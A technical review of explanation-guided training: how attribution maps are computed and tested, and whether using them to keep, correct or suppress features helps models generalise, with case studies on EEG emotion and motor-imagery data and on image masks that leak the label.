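# Using explanations to choose or reweight input features so that models generalise to new data distributions

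## Attribution maps, distribution shift and the idea of training on explanations

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score, called its relevance, for how much that part contributed to a model's output. The parts are usually pixels or small patches in a photograph, words in a sentence, and entries in a medical record. Researchers developed these maps to inspect finished models, and most work on them still has that aim. A smaller literature uses them during training to decide which features a model should keep, weight more heavily, weight less or unlearn, in the hope that the model will work on data that differ from its training data. Explanation-guided training is any training in which attribution maps alter the inputs, the features or the loss (the quantity that training minimises).

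Training on explanations addresses distribution shift, a difference between the data available in training (the source distribution) and the data on which the model must work (the target distribution). Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average error on the source data and takes no special measure against shift. It rewards the use of any feature that helps predict the label. These include stable features, whose relation to the label is the same in source and target, and shortcuts, which predict the label in the source but not in the target.

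In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 search-engine results for each. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% on the test set. Attribution maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and it was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so gender was a good predictor of the label there. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained. Accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. The maps exposed the reliance on gender, but people had to recognise it as a fault and add new photographs to reduce it. Explanation-guided training tries to automate some or all of that work.

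*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) distinguishes subpopulation shift, where the proportions of known groups (such as male nurses) change, from domain generalisation, where a model trains on one or more source distributions and must work on an unseen target distribution. Average accuracy can hide a failure in either case, so researchers often also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. This is often the subgroup where the shortcut leads to wrong predictions. Medina and colleagues also note that no algorithm consistently beats ordinary training across datasets, which makes ordinary training a stronger baseline than it sounds.

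### Computing a map

The simplest map is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a linear model, whose score for a class is $S(x) = w^\top x + b$. Here the size of each weight gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular input $x_0$ it behaves approximately as if it were, with weights

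$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

The value of the map at each pixel is the largest absolute value of $w$ across the three colour channels. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, and it shows which pixels would change the score most if altered slightly.

A gradient map shows how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel, which is slightly different from showing which pixels produced the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the difference with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the map gives $x$ no relevance, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to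 1. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, has the same defect.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the flat-function example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the relevance is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the full change in the output. In general, the relevances sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Each map takes 20 to 300 gradient computations and depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one that satisfies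 certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give four new sets of axioms that only this method satisfies.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, uses no gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity to divide among the neurons of the layer below, then the layer below that, and so on down to the pixels. The total must stay the same at every layer. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and connects to neuron $k$ above it with weight $w_{ik}$, then $k$ passes down to $i$ the share

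$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}.$$

Suppose $k$ has relevance 6 and two inputs, which contribute 3 and −1 to it. The contributions sum to 2, so the inputs receive relevance 9 and −3. The negative value is evidence against the prediction. When contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become very large, so practical versions add a small constant to the denominator, and relevance is no longer exactly conserved. DeepLIFT, a closely related method, distributes the difference between the output and the output at a chosen reference input.

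SHAP comes from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(T)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $T$ are known. With $M$ features in total, the relevance of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(M-|T|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big).$$

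The attribution $\phi_i$ is the average change in expected output when feature $i$ is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so in practice people approximate this average. For a linear model with independent features, $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the feature's difference from its mean.

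These methods can give different attributions even for a model that is fully understood. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller input, while the Shapley calculation assigns half to each variable. They call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". A training method that acts on relevance therefore depends on a choice of attribution method that the data do not settle.

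Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, applies to convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small grids called feature maps. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient of the class score $y$ over the $Z$ cells of each, and uses the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

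The ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks used) but takes little compute to produce, and many explanation-guided methods for images rely on it.

### Testing a map by removing features

A map is faithful if it correctly reports what the model uses. Nobody can check this by looking, because a map that matches human intuition may still misdescribe the model. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed a test by destruction. Rank the regions of an image by relevance, overwrite the highest-ranked region with random values, record the class score, and carry on down the list. If the ranking is good, the score should fall steeply. Researchers call this order "most relevant first" (MoRF), and summarise the resulting curve by the average drop over $L$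 steps, the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}) \Big\rangle.$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. A second test uses the opposite order, "least relevant first" (LeRF), and the score should stay high for as long as possible. The area between perturbation curves (ABPC) combines both tests in one number, the average of LeRF minus MoRF. Removal in random order is the control.

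Samek and colleagues ran the MoRF test on 5,040 images from each of three collections, overwriting up to 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of each image. LRP did best on all three. They used the same classifier, trained on MIT Places photographs, for both the Places test images and SUN397, a different collection of scenes. Input gradients were at first clearly better than random order on Places, but worse than random on SUN397. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 images lie outside the region where the classifier had learned anything reliable, so its gradients there mean little. Distribution shift can therefore make attribution maps less reliable, as well as predictions, though LRP held up better than gradients.

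Sundararajan and colleagues point out that removal tests use unnatural images, so the score may drop simply because the network's training data contained nothing like an image with missing patches. A steep curve may then reflect the damage more than the quality of the ranking. Agreement between methods can also be weak. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the effect of covering patches of the image, the rank correlation was 0.25, higher than the 0.17 to 0.22 for the other methods they tried.

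Even a perfectly faithful map describes only the classifier. Samek and colleagues write that "a heatmap always represents the classifier's view". A faithful map of the first doctor-and-nurse classifier correctly highlights hair, because that classifier relies on it.

### Keep, correct or suppress

The proposal is that attribution can locate the input characteristics a model needs under distribution shift. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2022) state it as a hypothesis about brain signals in *Toward the application of XAI methods in EEG-based systems*. Its three versions call for different and sometimes opposite actions in response to the same attribution map.

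One version keeps the features that the attribution map marks as relevant. It usually does this with a mask, an array the size of the input (or of a layer's activations) that specifies which parts to keep, remove or treat as irrelevant. In the simplest form, from *Strategies to exploit XAI to improve classification systems* (Apicella, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, 2023), the mask is 1 wherever relevance is positive and 0 elsewhere, and the model receives the input multiplied by the mask.

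A recent variant protects the marked regions and varies everything else. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a small robot car in simulation and want it to drive on other tracks and in the real world. They first train a teacher model on randomly varied scenery and compute its DeepLIFT map $A$, scaled from 0 to 1, for each camera image. They then make an altered copy $x^F$ of the image, changing texture, lighting and colour but preserving shapes, and blend the two:

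$$\tilde{x} = x + (1 - A)\odot(x^F - x).$$

The blending leaves a pixel with relevance 1 unchanged and replaces a pixel with relevance 0 with its altered version. On a simulated track absent from training, the new model covered an average distance of 10.7 in lane following, against 9.1 for the teacher and 4.0 for a model trained with no variation. Random variation alone produced most of the improvement over the model trained without it. The new model also had extra loss terms tying its actions and maps to the teacher's, so the further gain can't be credited to the blending alone. The method also assumes that the teacher steers by looking at the lane, because if it steered by a landmark beside the track, the blending would preserve the landmark.

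The mask can also come from a second network. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a "masker" alongside the classifier. They reward the masker for masks that keep the classifier confident on the marked region and unconfident on the rest, and they train the classifier to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask. They tested the method on VLCS, a benchmark of four photograph collections that share five classes, by training on one collection and testing on each of the others. It beat ordinary training on 8 of the 12 pairs and did worse on 4. Average accuracy was 65.9%, against 64.6% for ordinary training, and the results on single pairs ranged from a gain of almost 7 points to a loss of almost 8. Mask quality also mattered. When they replaced the learned masks with those of a general-purpose segmentation model, accuracy on test images from the training collection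 was lower than for the same system without any guidance (77.7% against 80.3% on one collection, and 79.7% against 81.8% on another).

Another version corrects the map with outside knowledge. Someone marks the parts of the input that should not matter, and training discourages the model from using them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), for instance, uses a gradient penalty, a loss term that penalises sensitivity to the marked parts. The paper cites a model that had learned that asthma lowers pneumonia patients' risk of returning to hospital. This was true in the records, because patients with asthma had received better care. A faithful map would have shown the model using asthma, but recognising that as a mistake required some medical knowledge.

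Medina and colleagues supply outside knowledge through a second label for the suspected shortcut (the background, for example), which avoids drawing a mask on every image. They train one classifier to predict the true label and another to predict the shortcut, and penalise overlap between the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps so that the main classifier relies on other parts of the image. On the hard task of Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog pictures whose backgrounds change between training and test, average accuracy rose from 77.4% with ordinary training to 82.2%, and worst-group accuracy rose from 54.9% to 66.3%. The best competing method reached 55.4% in the worst group.

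Not all of Medina and colleagues' gains come from maps. Their method also draws training examples evenly from every combination of label and shortcut, which they found critical. On coloured handwritten digits, ordinary training got 33% average accuracy and their best variants got 69% to 70%. GroupDRO, an older method that uses the same group labels and even sampling but no maps, got 66%, so most of the improvement there came from the group labels.

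The remaining version suppresses the features that the map marks, on the theory that those a model relies on most are the most likely to be shortcuts. Ross and colleagues described an early form. They train a model, mark the inputs where its gradients are largest, train a second model with a penalty on those inputs, and repeat until accuracy drops or the maps stop changing. This produces several models that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert then picks one. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) describes a method that searches for the regions whose removal would flip the prediction to another class, replaces them, and adds the altered images to the training set, so that the model has to learn from the rest of the image.

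### Two features and one map

A small calculation shows why the three versions can give different results. Suppose a label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a model sees two features, S and B, which also take the values +1 and −1 and are independent given the label. S is a stable feature that agrees with the label 80% of the time in both the source and the target. B is a shortcut that agrees with the label 95% of the time in the source but 10% of the time in the target.

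The best possible model of the source data adds up the evidence from each feature on the log-odds scale:

$$\ln\frac{P(+1 \mid S,B)}{P(-1 \mid S,B)} = S\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} + B\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 1.39\,S + 2.94\,B.$$

The sum always has the same sign as B because 2.94 is larger than 1.39, so S changes only the model's confidence. Every faithful attribution map ranks B first. The input gradients are 1.39 for S and 2.94 for B. Both features average zero, so the linear SHAP formula gives attributions of the same two sizes, as do integrated gradients from a baseline of zero.

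A model that keeps B is therefore right 95% of the time in the source but 10% of the time in the target, while a model that uses S alone is right 80% of the time in both. If B instead agreed with the label 95% of the time in the target too, dropping it would lower accuracy by 15 points in both the source and the target.

| Action | Accuracy in source | Accuracy in target if B is a shortcut | Accuracy in target if B is stable |
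|---|---|---|---|
| Keep B (with or without S) | 95% | 10% | 95% |
| Drop B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The source data, the trained model and its map are identical in the two situations, so no procedure that uses only the map can choose correctly in both. Keeping the top feature is right if B is stable and disastrous if B is a shortcut. Suppressing it is wrong if B is stable, but that mistake does much less harm. The chance that B is a shortcut has to be estimated from something other than the map. With these numbers, someone who doesn't know which situation they are in should drop B if they put that chance above 15/85, or about 18%.

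Milder reweighting has the same problem. Halving B's weight from 2.94 to 1.47 leaves it above 1.39, so every decision stays the same and accuracy in the target stays at 10%. Once the weight falls below 1.39, S determines every decision. Real models have many features and change more gradually, but the example shows that a map can look noticeably better balanced even when no decision has changed.

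Unlabelled data from the target would reveal a change but not which feature had become less reliable. S and B agree with each other 77% of the time in the source and 26% in the target. The same 26% would appear if B had stayed at 95% and S had fallen to about 23%, in which case the model should keep B. Labels from the target would show which feature had become less reliable. A second labelled source in which B was less reliable, or knowledge of what B is, might also be enough.

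Theoretical arguments for explanation-guided training tend to assume this missing piece. Hong and colleagues bound how much a model's squared error can differ between source and target, but they assume that the label depends on the marked object in the same way in both. In the example, this means assuming that the mask marks S. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) reports strong results on most pairs of VLCS collections, but lists a related limitation, which is that keeping explanations consistent may make a model less flexible where the causal features of a label vary substantially between domains.

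## Reading emotions from brain signals across recording sessions

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A classifier trained to recognise emotions from one recording session may do badly on the next, even if the person, equipment and task stay the same. EEG is therefore a good way to test whether attribution maps can be used to find stable features. Apicella and colleagues tried this in 2022, using the hypothesis about brain signals described above.

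EEG is non-stationary, meaning that its statistical properties change over time. Behaviour, mental state and the contact between electrodes and skin all vary between sessions. Measurements differ even more between people, because anatomy and skull conductivity also affect them. The same emotion can therefore produce quite different measurements. If some of the features a model uses remain informative despite these differences, a new model built on them should generalise better.

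### The SEED experiment

SEED is a public dataset of EEG recordings from 15 people watching film clips chosen to induce negative, neutral or positive emotions. Each person took part in three sessions about a week apart and watched 15 clips per session, each roughly four minutes long. The recordings have 62 channels, one per electrode. For each second and each channel, the dataset supplies the differential entropy of the signal (a measure of its spread, closely related to the logarithm of its power) in five frequency bands: delta (1–3 Hz), theta (4–7), alpha (8–13), beta (14–30) and gamma (31–50). This gives 62 × 5 = 310 features per second of EEG.

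Apicella and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, on data from one session. They explained its outputs with input gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They then ran the removal tests described earlier, setting components to zero and tracking accuracy. They removed single features, whole electrodes and whole frequency bands, scoring each electrode or band by the mean relevance of its features. They ran every test on data from both the training session and a different one.

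LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT produced steep, very similar curves. Input gradients and guided backpropagation were less reliable, and guided backpropagation sometimes missed the relevant components even in the training session. This ranking may not carry over to other EEG models. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), which tests attribution on large pretrained EEG models, reports that no method is best for every combination of model and task.

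The maps looked more reliable on the other session than on the training session. Apicella and colleagues attribute this to the classifier. On data from the training session, it scores the chosen class much higher than the others, so several components can be removed without changing the prediction. On data from the other session, the scores are closer together, and a small change can flip the prediction. The steeper curve on the other session probably reflects a more fragile classifier, so it is weak evidence that the maps improved.

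### Per-sample and averaged relevance

The most informative comparison is between two ways of ranking the components. Per-sample relevance ranks them using the attribution map of the sample being tested, so the ranking changes from one second of EEG to the next. Averaged relevance ranks them by their mean relevance over the training session, so all samples share one ranking.

Ranking components by per-sample relevance worked well, as removing them in that order made accuracy fall steeply. When the researchers fed the network one component at a time, the components with the highest per-sample relevance were enough for high accuracy.

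Relevance averaged across samples was a much weaker guide to which components mattered. Removing the components that ranked highest on average did not cause a steep fall in performance, and for frequency bands the curve overlapped with the one for random removal. When the network received one component at a time, the averaged ranking beat random choice but was far worse than the per-sample ranking. Apicella and colleagues conclude that the methods can find the components that matter for each sample but do not seem able to find a set that matters for most samples.

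Averaging relevance maps across samples can lose information about which electrode matters in each sample, even within a single session with no drift and accurate maps. Suppose each of ten electrodes carries the decisive evidence in a different tenth of the samples. Each sample's map identifies the right electrode, but the average relevance is the same for all ten. A ranking based on that average is therefore arbitrary, and a model that keeps only one electrode has the evidence it needs in just a tenth of the samples.

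Only averaged relevance can give a fixed set of features in advance. Someone designing a headset with ten electrodes, or a model with fewer inputs, must choose those electrodes or inputs before the new session begins. Per-sample relevance can be computed only after all 62 channels have been recorded for the new sample and the original model has made its prediction.

Per-sample relevance would not necessarily correct that prediction either. Suppose three electrodes contribute +3, +1 and −5 to a score that is positive for a happy person and negative for a sad one. The total is −1, so the model predicts sadness. If the person is in fact happy, keeping only the most relevant electrode, the one contributing −5, repeats the mistake. Apicella and colleagues did not test such cases because they used only correctly classified samples. Keeping the inputs most relevant to a prediction tends to preserve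 that prediction, so some of the high accuracy with per-sample relevance results from this choice of samples.

### From the curves to a better model

The abstract is more optimistic than these results. In it, Apicella and colleagues write that many relevant components are shared across sessions and "can be used to build a system able to generalise better". They did not build such a system or train a new model on the selected features. Every test used the original network with parts of its input set to zero. The published curves come from a single subject, although the researchers report similar behaviour in the others. They also mention in the abstract that relevance depends heavily on the individual input, which makes a fixed selection difficult.

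The weak results for averaged relevance don't rule out such a system either. Neighbouring electrodes pick up overlapping signals, and a network trained on all 62 may rely a little on each of many electrodes. Zeroing a few would then have little effect, but a network trained from scratch on those few might still do well, and only retraining would show whether it does.

Evidence this narrow is still common. *EEG-MFTNet* (2026), a study of imagined hand movements across sessions, tests its attribution maps only on correctly classified trials from the one subject and session with the highest accuracy. For right-hand movements, removing the top 20% of electrodes lowered the model's confidence from almost 0.95 to about 0.75, and removing 40% lowered it to about 0.70. With 60% removed, confidence rose to about 0.80, which is hard to explain if the maps rank electrodes accurately by importance.

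A companion paper by Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, *XAI approach for addressing the dataset shift problem*, proposes the full procedure but does not test it. A model makes predictions, an attribution method explains them, and the explanations guide how features are selected or transformed for later inputs. The procedure would suppress features that lead to bad classifications, such as those peculiar to one person, so that a new user could skip calibration. However, identifying features peculiar to one person requires a comparison across people, which one model's attribution map cannot provide. The same group later trained models with relevance masks, but on photographs.

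### What normalisation achieves without attribution

Any benefit from attribution has to be weighed against simpler ways of handling drift. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2022), in *On The Effects Of Data Normalisation For Domain Adaptation On EEG Data*, tested one of the simplest on SEED. They rescaled each feature using the mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ of its own session:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}.$$

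Suppose a feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in one session, and mean 14 and standard deviation 4 in the next. A raw value of 12 is above average in the first session and below average in the second. Rescaling by each session's mean and standard deviation turns it into +1 in the first and −0.5 in the second, so the model can tell the two cases apart.

For each person, the researchers trained on the earlier sessions and tested on the last. Guessing among the three emotions would give about 33%.

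| Normalisation | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 63.6% |
| Training-data mean and deviation for all sessions | 64.9% | 62.3% |
| Each session's own mean and deviation | 83.9% | 85.6% |

Rescaling each session separately raised the network's accuracy by 38 points without any attribution. A method designed for distribution shift, which trains the network to represent source and target data similarly, scored 43.2% without rescaling and 83.8% with it, so it gave no improvement over rescaling alone.

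The comparison with attribution isn't entirely even, because computing the test session's mean and deviation requires unlabelled data from that session, which a feature selection fixed in advance does not need. The method also works best when each session contains a similar mix of emotions, as SEED's sessions do. If one session had mostly sad films, its mean would partly reflect sadness, and subtracting it would remove some of the signal. Still, the size of the gain suggests that much of the drift in SEED consists of shifts in level and scale. Features that drift in this way are worth correcting, because a selection method that discarded them would lose useful information.

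### Selecting features and retraining

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2023) carried out the retraining step in *The effects of layer-wise relevance propagation-based feature selection for EEG classification*. The task was to recognise which movement a person was imagining. One dataset had nine people and four kinds of movement, and the other had 54 people and two kinds. For both, they trained on a person's first session and tested on the second. They trained a convolutional network, used LRP to score the features it had extracted, masked the 10% with the lowest relevance, and retrained only the final classifier on the rest.

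Accuracy rose in all six combinations of dataset and network, by between 0.18 and 2.24 points. The gains were statistically significant for two of the three networks. When Nam and colleagues replaced LRP with three conventional feature-selection methods on the smaller dataset, accuracy did not differ significantly. With EEGNet, for example, LRP reached 72.9% and the conventional methods 73.0% to 73.1%. Nam and colleagues did not test retraining the classifier without a mask or with a random one, so the second round of training may account for part of the gain.

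They also retrained EEGNet's classifier on only the lowest-ranked 10% of features, and accuracy was about 25%, which is chance for four classes. Retraining on the highest-ranked 10% worked far better but still fell short of the full 90%. LRP had clearly separated useful features from useless ones. Dropping the useless ones made little difference, presumably because the network already relied on them very little.

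Some routine evaluation choices change accuracy by more than these gains. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, trained models on one SEED session and tested them on another. They saved copies of each model during training and used labels from the test session to pick the best copy. Choosing among 80 copies instead of five raised one model's accuracy by 8.1 points on the trials used for choosing, and by 4.5 points on other trials from that session. When they chose with a separate validation session, the extra copies brought no clear improvement. A gain of one or two points from attribution therefore means little unless the models with and without attribution were both selected without test-session labels.

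He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning for Cross-Subject, Cross-Population EEG Emotion Decoding*, report the most encouraging result for a fixed selection of channels. Using SEED's positive and negative clips, they held out each of the 15 participants in turn and trained a model on the other 14. They then froze the model and learned a mask for each of those 14 people. Each mask multiplied every channel by a number between 0 and 1, and penalties pushed most of these numbers towards zero. They kept only the channels whose mask score passed a threshold in all 14 people, retrained the model on those channels, and tested it on the held-out person.

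Accuracy was 92.8% with all 62 channels, stayed close to that with an average of six, and fell with an average of two. The learned masks serve the same purpose here as averaged relevance, but requiring agreement among 14 people adds information that an average lacks. This rule would drop a channel that matters a great deal in one person and hardly at all in the others, even though its average could be high. It would not remove a shortcut common to all 14 people.

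It is unclear how much the masks helped, because He and colleagues compare the small sets only with the full set, and six other electrodes might have done as well. *BrainCodes* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. It describes a pretrained EEG model whose developers ignored the task when choosing electrodes and simply spaced them as far apart as possible on the head. With four electrodes, the model kept an average of 91% of its full score across three datasets, including 83% on imagined movements. These percentages somewhat overstate how well small sets work, since even guessing would achieve part of the full score, and the tasks did not include emotion. Even so, a claim for attribution-based selection should include a comparison with evenly spaced electrodes.

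He and colleagues also ran their channel selection only on SEED. On another dataset, which involved telling positive from neutral emotions, their full model reached 80.2% on new healthy people but 59.1% when trained on healthy people and tested on people with depression. Nobody yet knows whether the selected channels would help with a shift of that size.

### Rankings that do not carry over

Other studies report that small sets of electrodes work well, though their safeguards against error vary. *Unraveling motor imagery brain patterns using explainable AI based Shapley values* reports that eight electrodes chosen with SHAP reached 86.5% and 88.7% accuracy across people on two datasets of imagined movement. In *SHAP-AAD* (2025), where the task is to detect which sound a listener is attending to, cutting 64 channels to eight lowered one subject's accuracy only from 91.1% to 89.1%. However,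 the researchers averaged SHAP values over all samples and cross-validation folds, so the test recordings probably influenced which channels were chosen. The most important channels also differed between subjects.

*SHAP analysis of an improved EEG-based mental workload classification framework* describes channel importance as unchanged across subjects and sessions, but its SHAP values vary enough that the ranking could easily change from one person to another. The top channel has a mean SHAP value of 0.000135 and a standard deviation of 0.000087. The tenth channel's mean is 0.000098, so the gap between the two is less than half the top channel's standard deviation.

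Studies also disagree about which frequency bands matter. *An Enhanced Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Framework for Cross-Dataset EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports consistently high SHAP values for beta and gamma. In He and colleagues' study, alpha alone gave 88.0% accuracy and beta alone only 59.7%. The models and data differ, so each result may be accurate for its own model, but neither provides a list of bands that someone could safely reuse elsewhere. When He and colleagues removed any one of their seven bands and retrained, accuracy changed by less than a point. If the bands carry this much overlapping information, it is less surprising that Apicella and colleagues found little difference between removing bands by averaged relevance and removing them at random.

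The highest-ranked channels may be the wrong ones to keep. *Explainable Convolutional Channel Ranking (ECCR) for EEG-Based Detection of Idiopathic Absence Seizures* reports that channels with moderate relevance gave the most useful and consistent information, and suggests that noise or artefacts specific to one person often affect channels with very high relevance. Its model's accuracy was 82.2% in ordinary cross-validation and 73.8% on people left out of training. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* cites earlier work showing that accuracy is badly inflated when segments from the same person appear in both training and test data, because the model can recognise the person and use that as a shortcut.

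Dropping channels can also reduce accuracy when the distribution shifts, even if it does little harm otherwise. *Interpretable Spectral Features for Cross-Session EEG Biometric Identification and Verification* studies how to identify people from their EEG on a different day, ranking channels on the training data alone. When the model also had calibration data, the top 16 channels gave 97.5% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for all 64. Without calibration, all 64 channels gave 44.8% and the top four gave 26.4%.

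## Photographs reweighted with their own attribution maps

In 2023 Apicella and colleagues retrained classifiers on inputs altered with attribution maps, which they had not done in their EEG study. They used three public image collections, each with ten classes. CIFAR10 (32 by 32 pixels) and STL10 (96 by 96 pixels) contain colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned ResNet18, a convolutional network pretrained on the large ImageNet collection, for the photographs and trained a small fully connected network for the clothing. The baseline is the accuracy of these models on unaltered test images.

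To choose an attribution method, they ran removal tests on input gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. All three worked on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR10, only integrated gradients produced curves of the expected shape, and on STL10 this method did somewhat better than input gradients. They therefore used it to make all the masks.

### Binary masks and learned masks

Apicella and colleagues tried two training schedules with the binary mask, which keeps only the pixels with positive relevance. In schedule A, they fine-tuned the classifier on masked images only. In schedule B, they fine-tuned it on the original images and then on the masked ones. They masked the test images for both schedules.

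Negative relevance may also help a classifier, so the second approach trains networks to use the whole map. Two small networks compress the image and the map to 128 numbers each. A third, the Mixer, turns both sets of numbers into a soft mask that multiplies the image. The classifier stays frozen while these three networks train.

| Model | CIFAR10 | STL10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no mask | 85.7% | 66.3% | 87.3% |
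| Binary mask, schedule A | 90.9% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Binary mask, schedule B | 95.8% | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| Soft mask | 87.6% | 68.6% | 99.9% |

Apicella and colleagues report a 36% gain on STL10 from binary masks in the text of their paper, but the accuracies in their table differ by 31.9 points. Soft masks added only about two points on the photographs but cut the error rate on Fashion-MNIST from 12.7% to 0.1%. The researchers think the small gain on photographs may be due to information lost in compression or a poorly chosen Mixer.

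### How the correct class gets into the mask

An attribution map explains the score of one class, so someone has to choose the class. Apicella and colleagues used the correct class for both training and test images. They call this assumption "unrealistic", since nobody knows the correct class of a new image, but they wanted to find out whether a map of how an ideal model should behave could help an actual one. However, such a map can raise accuracy simply by revealing the label.

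A linear classifier with two inputs shows how the class chosen for the mask can decide the prediction. Its weights are (1, −1) for class 1 and (−1, 1) for class 2, so the input (1, 1) scores zero for both. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give each input its weight times its value. The map for class 1 is therefore (1, −1), and keeping the positive part leaves (1, 0), which the classifier assigns to class 1. The map for class 2 is (−1, 1), which leaves (0, 1), and the classifier assigns that to class 2.

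The mask can change the prediction even when the input clearly favours the other class. The input (3, 1) scores 2 for class 1 and −2 for class 2. If the correct label is 2, the mask for class 2 leaves (0, 1) and the classifier predicts class 2. With positive inputs, masks for the correct class always give 100% accuracy, even if the labels are assigned at random. A mask for the model's predicted class would only repeat the mistake, as in the three-electrode example.

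Deep networks are not linear, so removing the unfavourable pixels will not always produce the chosen class. But a retrained network can also learn to recognise a class from the shape of the mask. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only binary masks, with no pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Apicella and colleagues used the same dataset and type of network, but they kept every pixel with positive relevance, while Rong and Leemann's masks marked a fixed share of the most relevant pixels.

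Rong and colleagues also separate the two sources of information. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixel values add once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is the information the mask adds once the masked image is known. If all removed pixels have the same value, a network can usually work out the mask from the image. The third term is then close to zero, and the mask's own information counts almost in full. Rong and colleagues confirmed that a small network could identify such pixels with hardly any errors. Apicella and colleagues set every removed pixel to zero.

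The Mixer can use the label even more easily, because it receives the map for the correct class and training rewards any mask that makes the frozen classifier output that class. Identifying one class out of ten takes far fewer than 128 numbers. This plausibly explains the 99.9% score on Fashion-MNIST, where the underlying classifier was still the one that scored 87.3%.

### Explanations that encode the label

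Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, formally describe explanations that predict better than their contents should allow. In one example, an explanation shows a patient's height if pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour if a cold is likely. Neither fact bears on the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the likely diagnosis by seeing which fact is shown.

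Suppose an explanation selects a set of inputs $v$, whose values are $a$. Let $E_v$ be 1 when the explanation selects $v$ and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes the label $y$ if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a.$$

In words, once the selected values are known, the fact that the explanation selected them still carries information about the label.

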